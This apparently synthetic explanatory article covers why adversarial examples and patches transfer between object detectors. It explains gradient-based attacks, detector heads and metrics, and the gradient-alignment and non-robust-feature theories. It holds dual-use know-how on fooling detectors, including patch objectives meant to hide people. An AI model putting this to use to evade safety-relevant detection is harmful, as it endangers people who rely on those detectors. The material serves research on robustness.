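# Why adversarial examples transfer between object detectors: architecture differences, model bias and input diversity

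## Adversarial examples, transfer and the parts of an object detector

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, and got AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, to label them "ostrich". They also observed what researchers call transfer, in which images made to fool one network often fool another, even one that has a different number of layers or was trained on different pictures.

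Object detectors draw boxes around the people, cars or dogs in a picture and label each one. Adversarial examples also transfer between detectors, but unevenly. Transfer is strong within a family of similar designs, often weak between families, and different in one direction than in the other, as *AdvSerial* (2026) found for pedestrian detectors. Explaining this pattern requires knowing how a detector works inside. It also requires knowing how researchers measure transfer, because common metrics can rank the same attacks differently.

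### Making an adversarial example

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on one model, called the surrogate or source, and hopes that it also works on another, called the target. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and black-box if the attacker knows nothing of its inner workings. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds "gray-box" for partial knowledge. A transfer attack is white-box on the surrogate, whose inner workings the attacker uses to compute the example, and black-box on the target.

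The alteration is either a perturbation or a patch. A perturbation is a small change spread over all pixels within a stated bound, usually the max norm (L∞), which lets no pixel value move by more than ε (epsilon). In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at 16 or below, on the common scale of 0 to 255, for most of their work, because people see such changes as faint noise if they see them at all. A patch is a visible pattern that fills one region of the image and has no limit on its contrast. Attackers usually compute a new perturbation for each image, but one patch can work on many. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained a patch on 10,000 photographs of people so that it would work on all of them.

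The simplest recipe for a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, and θ the weights of the surrogate, which stay fixed. J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little, and the sign function keeps only the direction (+1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is zero). So with ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 if raising it raises the loss, and 112 if raising it lowers the loss, however steep the slope. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels and every pixel could change by at most ε, changing each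 one by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss would increase the loss the most.

A real network's loss bends, so the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to what happens a long step away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many short steps and computed a new gradient at each:

$$x^{adv}_0 = x, \qquad x^{adv}_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{adv}_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{adv}_n, y)\big)\Big\}$$

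The index n counts the steps, and α is the step size. Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. With α = 1 and ε = 16, their rule for the number of steps gives 20. They called this the basic iterative method, though most later papers call it I-FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which is often used in work on detectors, is closely related. Neither the one-step nor the iterative form guarantees an error, so *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) calls its images "candidate" adversarial images and distinguishes them from those that a network actually misclassifies.

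### From pixels to boxes

J is easy to choose for a classifier because each image has one label. A detector makes many predictions per image, so it helps to follow an image through a specific detector. Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is a good example because its parts are easy to tell apart.

An object detector first passes an image through its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that slide small filters across the image. The backbone has usually been trained beforehand to classify pictures. From a photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels, it produces a feature map, which is a grid of about 60 by 40 cells, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describe the surrounding stretch of image. The head is everything that turns this map into boxes, classes and scores.

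The detector places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every cell, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 across the picture. For each anchor, a small network computes an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and four numbers that shift and resize the box to fit. Neighbouring anchors often end up fitted to the same object, so the detector has to remove the duplicates.

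The detector removes overlapping boxes by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best box that remains. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. With an IoU limit of 0.7, Ren and colleagues had about 2,000 boxes per image left after NMS, and in testing they passed on at most the best 300. For each of these proposals, the second part of the head uses the features under the box to choose a class and adjust the edges again. A last round of NMS removes the remaining duplicates.

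Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. It first proposes regions, then classifies each one using the features pooled from inside it. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the proposal stage and predict boxes and class scores together, directly from each cell of the feature map. NMS then removes duplicate boxes.

The transformer-based family starts with DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. DETR also begins with a convolutional backbone, but its head has neither anchors nor NMS. It flattens the feature map into a sequence and passes it through an encoder, whose self-attention layers let every position use information from every other. A decoder then fills a fixed number of prediction slots, 100 in their model. Each slot starts from its own learned vector, called an "object query", and outputs either one box with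 a class or "no object". In training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot, so a second box on the same object counts as an error and the model learns not to predict duplicates. Carion and colleagues found that applying NMS to the output of the first decoder layer raised accuracy, because that layer still produced duplicates, while applying it to the last layers lowered accuracy slightly.

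These family names are imprecise. More than half of the weights in the basic DETR, a "transformer" detector, belong to its backbone (23.5 million of 41.3 million). That backbone is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network of a kind common in the other family, and Carion and colleagues compared DETR with Faster R-CNN models that also had a ResNet-50. Later designs mix features of the two families. *What Are Expected Queries in End-to-End Object Detection?* (2022) lists fully convolutional detectors that do without NMS, and a DETR variant whose queries are anchor boxes. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) describes two-stage DETRs that generate proposals first and use the best of them as queries.

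A common explanation of weak transfer, given in *Corrupting Attention* (2026), is that attacks built for convolutional detectors work on region proposals, anchors or objectness scores, and so lose much of their force on transformers, which lack these parts. The original DETR does lack them, but the explanation is less convincing for descendants that have brought proposals and anchors back.

### Why an object is hard to hide

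Suppose a person fills an area of 200 by 400 pixels in the photograph above. With one cell every 16 pixels, about 300 cells lie on the person, and nine anchors per cell give about 2,800 candidate boxes. Most fit badly and score low, but many score high, partly because Ren and colleagues trained the detector with every anchor that overlapped a true box with an IoU above 0.7 labelled as positive, not just the best one.

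Say that three of these candidates have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and that the detector reports anything above 0.5. Without an attack, NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two. If an attack pushes the first down to 0.1, NMS keeps the second, and the detector still finds the person. For the person to disappear all three have to fall below 0.5, together with every other box that NMS would otherwise have deleted. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, and they built their training objective for patches around it:

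$$L_{obj}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\ 0\}^2$$

P is the patch and Sᵢ is the score of the i-th candidate box once the patch is in the picture. 𝔼 is the average over training images I and over random changes θ to the patch's brightness, angle and similar properties (θ does not mean weights here). On this scale, a score above zero indicates an object. A candidate adds nothing to the sum once its score is below −1, so the optimisation works only on boxes that are still detected or close to it.

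DETR doesn't produce a large set of redundant boxes, but hiding an object from it still involves many outputs at once. If the slot that normally detects a person changes to "no object", another of the hundred slots may detect the person instead, because interactions between slots in the decoder are what prevent duplicates. An attack trained to lower thousands of separate grid scores may be poorly matched to this mechanism. However, every detector's head relies on features from the backbone, so a perturbation that corrupts the feature map can still do damage whatever the head's design.

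Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between attacks that hide objects, invent them or mislabel them. The aim determines what J stands for in the update rules above, so two papers that both report "an attack on a detector" may have attacked different outputs. Wu and colleagues lowered objectness scores or, for one-stage detectors, the score of the "person" class. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) adapted FGSM and PGD to DETR with a loss that covers class labels but not boxes.

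### What the example has to cross

Szegedy and colleagues distinguished transfer to a network with different settings, such as its number of layers or initial weights, from transfer to a network trained on different data. To test the second kind, they split MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two non-overlapping halves of 30,000 images. The error rate also depended on the direction of transfer. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of images in a network with layers of 100 units. In the reverse direction, the rate was 6.6%, though the distortions were slightly smaller. Random noise stronger than either set of distortions caused no errors in either network.

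For detectors, the first kind can be divided further, because the backbone and head can vary separately. An attacker may go from a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 to one with a ResNet-101, which changes the backbone but keeps the head, or from Faster R-CNN to YOLO, which belongs to another family. Papers describe both as transfer to "a different architecture". Nguyen and colleagues distinguish cross-backbone from cross-model transfer, and treat only cross-model transfer as evidence of a black-box capability. However, their cross-model category includes transfer from SSD to YOLO, which are both one-stage detectors, so a good cross-model result does not necessarily show transfer between families.

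Adversarial examples can also transfer between tasks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares object detectors with instance segmentation models, which outline each object pixel by pixel. Perturbations transferred between models with similar architectures, whatever the task, and transferred less between models with different architectures. This suggests that transfer happens largely through the backbone. However, the evidence is limited because some of the detectors and segmentation models are closely related. Mask R-CNN, one of the segmentation models, is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch for outlines.

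In practice, several of these factors change together. Wu and colleagues ran their YOLO models on images of 640 by 640 pixels and tested their Faster R-CNN models with the shorter side at 800, so even the input size differs between the families. When a patch transfers poorly from one family to the other, the head is only one possible cause. Separating the factors takes many models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) combines six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data into 60 models, and treats each ordered pair as a separate test, for a total of 3,600. Those models classify faces as real or manipulated and don't predict boxes, so the study's design is a better guide for work on object detectors than its results are.

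### Keeping score

The standard measure of a detector is average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as right if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box is at least a chosen threshold, and each true object can be matched to only one predicted box. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. AP is precision averaged over levels of recall, as boxes are added from the most to the least confident.

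Suppose the test images hold four people, and the detector returns four boxes. In order of confidence they are right, right, wrong, right, and one person goes unfound. Precision at the three hits is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, the missed person adds zero, and AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. Now an attack removes the second correct box and puts a false one at the top of the list, which then reads wrong, right, wrong, right. Precision at the two hits is 1/2 and 2/4, and AP falls to 0.25. (Benchmarks smooth the precision values before averaging, which shifts the figures a little.)

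AP is calculated for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over classes, but papers use the terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for an average over several IoU limits, while papers that test on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, commonly use "AP" for an average over classes and over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95. The numbers from Nazeri and colleagues below are this last kind of average.

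Attack success rate (ASR) is the rate at which an attack makes the model fail on inputs it handled correctly before. In the example, the detector had found three people and the attack hid one, so the ASR for hiding is 33%, while AP fell by almost two thirds. Part of the difference comes from the false box at the top of the list, which lowers AP but does not affect this ASR.

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different papers may not be comparable, because papers don't all use the same denominator or definition of success. The formula in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, divides the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number, including any made from images the model already got wrong. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using 5,000 images that every classifier in its test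 labelled correctly. For detectors, an attack might count as successful if it hides one person, or only if it removes every box in the image. The result also depends on the confidence threshold below which an object counts as hidden, so Wu and colleagues reported AP, which takes in all thresholds, alongside success rates.

Neither score relates the damage on the target to the damage on the surrogate. Nazeri and colleagues do so with a normalised transfer rate:

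$$TR = \frac{\text{AP lost by the target}}{\text{AP lost by the surrogate}}$$

Suppose both detectors start at 0.40. A strong attack lowers the surrogate to 0.10 and the target to 0.25, so they lose 0.30 and 0.15, and the rate is 0.15/0.30, or 50%. A weak attack lowers the surrogate to 0.30 and the target to 0.32, so they lose 0.10 and 0.08, and the rate is 0.08/0.10, or 80%. The weak attack has a much higher rate even though it does about half as much harm to the target.

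A weak attack can have a higher transfer ratio than a strong one because some of the damage has nothing to do with a shared weakness. Suppose noise of the permitted size lowers any detector's AP by 0.06. In the weak attack, this accounts for most of the loss for both the surrogate and the target, so the ratio is close to one. In the strong attack, the part aimed at the surrogate does more damage than the noise, so the ratio falls. A random-noise control, like the one Szegedy and colleagues ran on their digit classifiers, would show how much of a transfer rate comes from noise alone.

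Nazeri and colleagues made adversarial examples on a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, which scored 0.420 on clean COCO images, and tested them on a Faster R-CNN. In the table, C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a very small change that still causes an error. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Attack made on DETR | AP lost by DETR | Transfer rate | AP lost by Faster R-CNN |
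|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.127 | 66.9% | 0.085 |
| PGD | 0.325 | 54.8% | 0.178 |
| C&W | 0.315 | 66.7% | 0.210 |

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from rates like these that FGSM transfers best across architectures, perhaps because a single step depends less on gradients peculiar to DETR. They may be right, since Xie and colleagues observed that one-step attacks on classifiers can do better than iterative ones against unseen networks. But the table does not show this. FGSM did the least damage to Faster R-CNN of the three attacks, less than half as much as PGD, and its transfer rate is the highest because it also did so little damage to DETR. The attacks also had different limits on the size of the change, so the rates in the last column do not reliably rank the methods.

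The rate can also exceed 100% when the target model starts with a higher score than the surrogate, even if the attack leaves both at about the same score. PGD examples from the same DETR had a rate of 109.3% on a larger DETR with a ResNet-101 and a finer feature map. The larger model started at 0.449 and lost 109.3% of the 0.325 that the surrogate lost, which left it at about 0.094, compared with 0.095 for the surrogate.

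## Explanation from shared gradients and decision boundaries

The oldest explanation of transfer is geometric and rests on two premises. The first is that two models trained on the same task have similar loss gradients at the same image, so a change that raises one model's loss tends to raise the other's. The second is that their decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted class changes, lie close together, so a change that carries an image well past one boundary will usually carry it past the other. Researchers have measured both gradient similarity and the distance between boundaries, though mostly on small classifiers.

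### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier accounts blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

A linear model scores an image x by the dot product w·x, with one weight for each pixel value. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. A step like FGSM's, which moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If those values range from 0 to 1, and both ε and the average size of a weight are 0.01, each change adds an average of 0.0001 to the score, and together they add about 15.

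Under the shared-gradient explanation, a perturbation needs only to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the loss gradient, so many directions work. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image of a handwritten digit progressively further along the FGSM direction and recording the outputs of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The network misclassified the image over long, unbroken stretches of that line. A perturbation can therefore transfer to a second model with a roughly similar gradient, even if the two models don't share one exact weak point.

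Different models also often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from those data. They tested this by generating examples on a deep maxout network and running them through a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network, which is confident only near particular points and so is far from linear. On examples that the maxout network also misclassified, the linear classifier's errors matched the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network's errors matched it 54.3% of the time. The gap fits the hypothesis, but the RBF network's agreement was still far above the 11% or so expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour,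 and acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), reports the objections that the linear account may fail for large perturbations and that one study found dissimilar weights in models trained on the ImageNet photo dataset. The second objection counts against the idea that models share a linear classifier more than against the geometric explanation as a whole. A linear model's weights are its gradient, but two deep networks with very different weights can still respond to pixels in much the same way.

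### How much the target's loss rises

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the argument into a formula. Write ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the clean image and g for the gradient of the target's loss ℓ at the same image. For a small step δ, the target's loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top g$$

The attacker doesn't know g, and so takes the step of length ε that raises the surrogate's loss the most, δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. (Length here is ordinary Euclidean length, the L2 norm.) Substituting this step gives the rise in the target's loss:

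$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

Suppose ε = 1 and the target gradient has norm 4. If the angle θ between the two gradients has a cosine of 1, the target's loss rises by 4, the same as in a white-box attack on the target. A cosine of 0.5 gives a rise of 2, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.4. With a cosine of 0.1, the attacker would need a step ten times as long to match the white-box attack, and the linear approximation may no longer hold over that distance.

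A cosine of 0.1 is still far above chance. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude. A random step of the same length would therefore change the target's loss by about 0.01, and would be as likely to lower it as to raise it. This is why random noise does much less harm than a transferred perturbation, even one from a poorly aligned surrogate.

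FGSM limits the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change, so its step is ε·sign(ĝ). The rise in the target's loss becomes ε(A − D), where A is the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient entries where the two gradients agree in sign, and D is the same sum where they disagree. Agreement therefore matters most at the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

### Sensitivity, alignment and a stable surrogate

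The norm ‖g‖ depends only on the target, while the cosine depends on both the target and the surrogate. If the target's loss is steep, any given step does more damage, whichever surrogate it came from. The formula leaves out the shape of the surrogate's loss away from the clean image. This shape matters because most attacks take many steps and can climb to a peak that exists only on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues therefore added a measure of the loss's stability, which is its variance at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples of the same kind of data. If the variance is high, different training images would have moved the peak, so the target probably has no peak there.

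The experiments used handwritten 8s and 9s, with surrogates and targets trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. Each had a strongly and a weakly regularised version (regularisation penalises complicated functions during training). Weakly regularised targets had larger gradients and were easier to fool. Strongly regularised surrogates had steadier losses, and their adversarial examples transferred better on average, even with a fifth of the training data. Across pairs of models, the cosine correlated with the ratio of the target's error under the transfer attack to its error under a direct attack. Tests on Android malware gave broadly similar results.

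Gradient norms are only comparable between models trained with the same algorithm. One of the logistic classifiers had the largest gradients of all, but it was not the easiest to fool.

Some transfer has little to do with aligned gradients. A random forest is a collection of decision trees and has no useful gradient, but adversarial examples from most other models fooled the forests that classified digits. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will cross many such thresholds by accident. The forests were much harder to fool on the malware data, where the attack changed only a few features.

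Differences in sensitivity can also make transfer stronger in one direction than the other, even though the cosine between two networks' gradients is the same in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary maxout network with an adversarially trained one, which had learned to resist adversarial examples by training on them. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made for the ordinary network, while the ordinary network had an error rate of 40.9% on examples made for the adversarially trained one.

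### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The formula concerns one direction, the surrogate's gradient. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many mutually orthogonal perturbations can each raise the loss enough to cause an error. If each must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² of them, rounded down (and never more than the number of pixel values). A cosine of 0.5 allows four directions, and 0.2 allows 25. A model that makes errors even when a step is only weakly aligned with the gradient therefore has many adversarial directions.

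The method builds such a set around the source model's gradient, then counts how many of the perturbations fool the source and how many also fool the target. The results for digit classifiers were:

| Source and target | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Two convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 |

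When the source and target were both fully connected networks, random mixtures of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from these networks. Convolutional networks, which are closer to a detector's backbone, shared about two dimensions, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. The perturbations were also large. A length of 5 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels is about 46 per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, almost three times the limit of 16 common for photographs.

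Tramèr and colleagues then measured the gap between different models' decision boundaries. They moved in a straight line from each test digit until one model's prediction changed, and recorded the distance. They did this in an adversarial direction, in a random direction, and towards the nearest digit of another class. They then measured the distance for a second model in the same direction, and took the difference between the two distances as the gap. For most pairs among a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, the gap was smaller than the distance from the digit to the first boundary, even in random directions. The exception was when the support vector machine was the source model, which gave much larger gaps in adversarial directions.

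A perturbation that overshoots the surrogate's decision boundary tends to transfer because the target's boundary is close to it. For two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap to 0.63. Even then, a perturbation of about 2.3 would on average cross both boundaries, and the attack used a perturbation of 5.

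### Vulnerable models that do not share examples

Tramèr and colleagues found that two accurate models can both be easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples, though some such pairs do share them.

Tramèr and colleagues ran one experiment without a surrogate model. They took the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and moved each digit along it towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. A direction computed from the data alone therefore lowers the accuracy of all four models, although it affects the convolutional network much less. They also proved that the linear and quadratic models must share this weakness if they are accurate on the task.

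The counterexample uses the same 3s and 7s with a small addition. Two central pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel is informative by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and tell the class from the sign of the product. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. After it, flipping the signs of the two pixels easily fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, and the usual gradient step easily fooled the linear model but not the quadratic one. To fool both, an attacker had to add the two perturbations together.

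In the formula's terms, both models are sensitive, but the cosine is close to zero. Although the dataset is artificial, the result shows that a model's design can determine which regularities it learns from a given set of images, and therefore whether it shares weaknesses with other models.

### Why gradients align at all

The main objection to the geometric explanation is that it doesn't explain why two separately trained networks should have similar gradients. Under the linear approximation, the cosine equals the fraction of the white-box damage that carries over to the target, so a correlation between cosine and transfer only confirms that the approximation is good enough. The class-average experiment suggests that the data is one cause of the similarity, and the data may also contain subtler patterns of the same sort (non-robust features, the subject of the next section). The two-pixel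 experiment suggests that the model's design is another cause.

A surrogate's training can also change transfer a great deal, even when its architecture stays fixed. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The gradients of adversarially trained targets aligned better with those of adversarially trained surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Attack results followed the same pattern. One attack on an adversarially trained Swin-L, a transformer, succeeded 0.53% of the time from an ordinary convolutional surrogate and 8.16% of the time from an adversarially trained surrogate with the same convolutional architecture. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the ordinary surrogates did better, by 35 percentage points on average. Djilani and colleagues also point out that the original evidence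 for gradient similarity and shared subspaces came from MNIST, which is far removed from modern vision models.

A more direct test is to change the alignment between models and check whether transfer changes too. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) adjusts a surrogate so that its internal features resemble those of a second, "witness" model. In one example from the paper, a perturbation from the original surrogate failed on the witness, while one from the adjusted surrogate succeeded. This suggests that similarity between models helps cause transfer and isn't merely correlated with it, although the similarity measured was between features, not gradients.

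### Tests from 2026

Adversarial examples from a steadier surrogate should transfer better as long as the surrogate's gradient still points the same way as the target's. Jiang and Chen (2026) ran a relevant test in *The Scissors Effect*, using six ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. The target was an ordinary Swin-B, which is a transformer, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16.

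| Largest change per pixel value in the surrogate's training | Attack success on Swin-B |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% |
| 1 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% |
| 4 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 44.4% |

Very light adversarial training more than doubled the success rate, but heavier training removed nearly all of that gain. The likely reason, which Jiang and Chen take from earlier work, is a trade-off in which adversarial training smooths the surrogate but also makes its gradient less similar to that of an ordinary target. A loss of gradient consistency may also have contributed. Jiang and Chen measured how well a model's gradient at an image agrees with its gradient at slightly altered copies. This consistency was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for two of the adversarially trained models, but only 0.80 for the most heavily trained one, which was trained at 8. The trade-off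 may also explain why adversarially trained surrogates did so badly against an ordinary target in *RobustBlack*, where the surrogate was chosen for high robustness and the attack could change pixel values by only 4.

The cosine at the clean image can also be a poor guide to an attack of many steps. If each step has length α, the first-order result applies afresh at every step, and the rises add up:

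$$\Delta\ell \approx \sum_n \alpha\,\lVert g_n\rVert\cos\theta_n$$

Here gₙ and θₙ are the target's gradient and the angle at the n-th image along the path. Jiang and Chen examined which images had a different outcome when the attacker randomly resized and shifted the image at each step. Whether the outcome changed had no detectable association with alignment at the clean image in any of eight surrogate–target pairs, but it was associated with alignment averaged over the ten steps in all eight. The typical correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between images. A running total of how far the target was from making an error had a stronger correlation, 0.34, but this measure is partly circular because its value at the last step is the outcome.

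Two other results fit the simple formula less well. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of radar signals, one attack had the higher gradient cosine with the targets for almost all of the later part of the optimisation, but the other attack transferred better. The paper attributes this to the first attack settling in a narrow region where surrogate and target happened to coincide. *FlyHack* (2026) compared small convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their gradients had an average cosine of −0.08, so a small step should on average have slightly lowered the target's loss, yet half of the perturbations transferred at a fixed size. There were only 24 outcomes, and some pairs may be well aligned despite the low average. Even so, a cosine near zero at the clean image does not rule out transfer by larger perturbations.

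### Two detectors with different heads

For a detector, the gradient passes through the head and then the backbone. By the chain rule,

$$g = B^\top h$$

The matrix B describes how strongly each pixel value affects each backbone feature. The vector h is the gradient of the loss with respect to those features, and it depends on the head. If two detectors had identical backbones, they would share the same B and differ only in h.

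Suppose a shared backbone has two features, each affected by different pixels, and the two detectors' heads have h = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. If pixels affect the first feature three times as strongly as the second, the pixel gradients are (3, 0) and (1.8, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.91. If pixels affect the second feature three times as strongly as the first, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 2.4), with a cosine of 0.24. A shared backbone therefore helps transfer most when pixels can easily change the features that both heads use. With different backbones, B also differs, and the formula allows the two detectors' perturbations to be nearly orthogonal.

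In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, perturbations carried over between models with the same backbone, which is consistent with this. However, the damage to a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone differed in detail from the damage to a Mask R-CNN with the same kind of backbone.

The gradient cosine between two detectors also depends on which losses are compared. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, use gradient cosines to choose surrogate detectors, and define the measure for models with similar optimisation objectives. That condition is hard to meet when the detectors have different heads. A loss that lowers thousands of anchor scores and one that pushes a single DETR slot towards "no object" may give a low cosine partly because their objectives differ. If another DETR slot starts detecting the object during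 the attack, the relevant gradient also changes.

Gradient norms are even harder to compare between detectors. If one detector sums its loss over 3,000 candidate boxes and another averages it, the first has a gradient norm 3,000 times as large for the same detections. A rise in loss is only meaningful relative to the rise that would make that detector miss the object.

These complications matter when transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. In *AdvSerial*, patches made on a DETR variant fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO detectors fooled the DETR variant 16% to 62% of the time. For a fixed pair of losses at a fixed image, the cosine between the gradients is the same in both directions, so alignment at the starting image can't produce this gap. The gap could come from a more sensitive target, a steadier surrogate, or the two attacks following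 different paths. *AdvSerial* attributes it to mismatched heads and training objectives, but success rates alone can't separate these causes. The formula also assumes a small step, and a patch changes its pixels by far more than that.

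## Explanation from shared features in the data

Separately trained networks may have similar gradients because they have learned the same patterns from their training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, including ones that people can't see, so networks trained on similar data probably rely on many of the same fragile patterns. A perturbation that reverses those patterns would then mislead all the networks.

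### Robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution D. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation δ from a permitted set Δ(x):

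$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but doesn't meet the second for any γ ≥ 0. Suppose a feature for pointed ears has an average y·f(x) of 0.8, and an attacker can lower this by at most 0.1. The average stays at 0.7 or above, so the feature is robust. If a faint texture averages 0.6 but the attacker can lower it by 1.5, to −0.9, the texture is non-robust and points to the wrong class after the attack.

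Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers this definition vacuous. For any robust feature, another function agrees with it on every image in the data distribution but gives the opposite answer on slightly altered copies. That function counts as a useful, non-robust feature even if the data contain no fragile pattern. Whether a network could learn such a function depends on the network, so the definition can't separate properties of the data from properties of the model. The case for non-robust features therefore rests mainly on experiments.

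### Training on mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then used PGD to perturb each training image until the network assigned it to a new class, and relabeled the image with that class. In one version, the new class was always the next one on the list, so birds were labeled "cat" and cats were labeled "deer". The perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 2.3 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. To a person, every label in the resulting training set looks wrong.

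A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible content, it would have labelled clean birds "cat" and got almost everything wrong. When Ilyas and colleagues scored its answers against the shifted labels, only 16.2% matched. It must have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations, so the patterns that the ResNet-50 associates with cats also occur in real photographs of cats.

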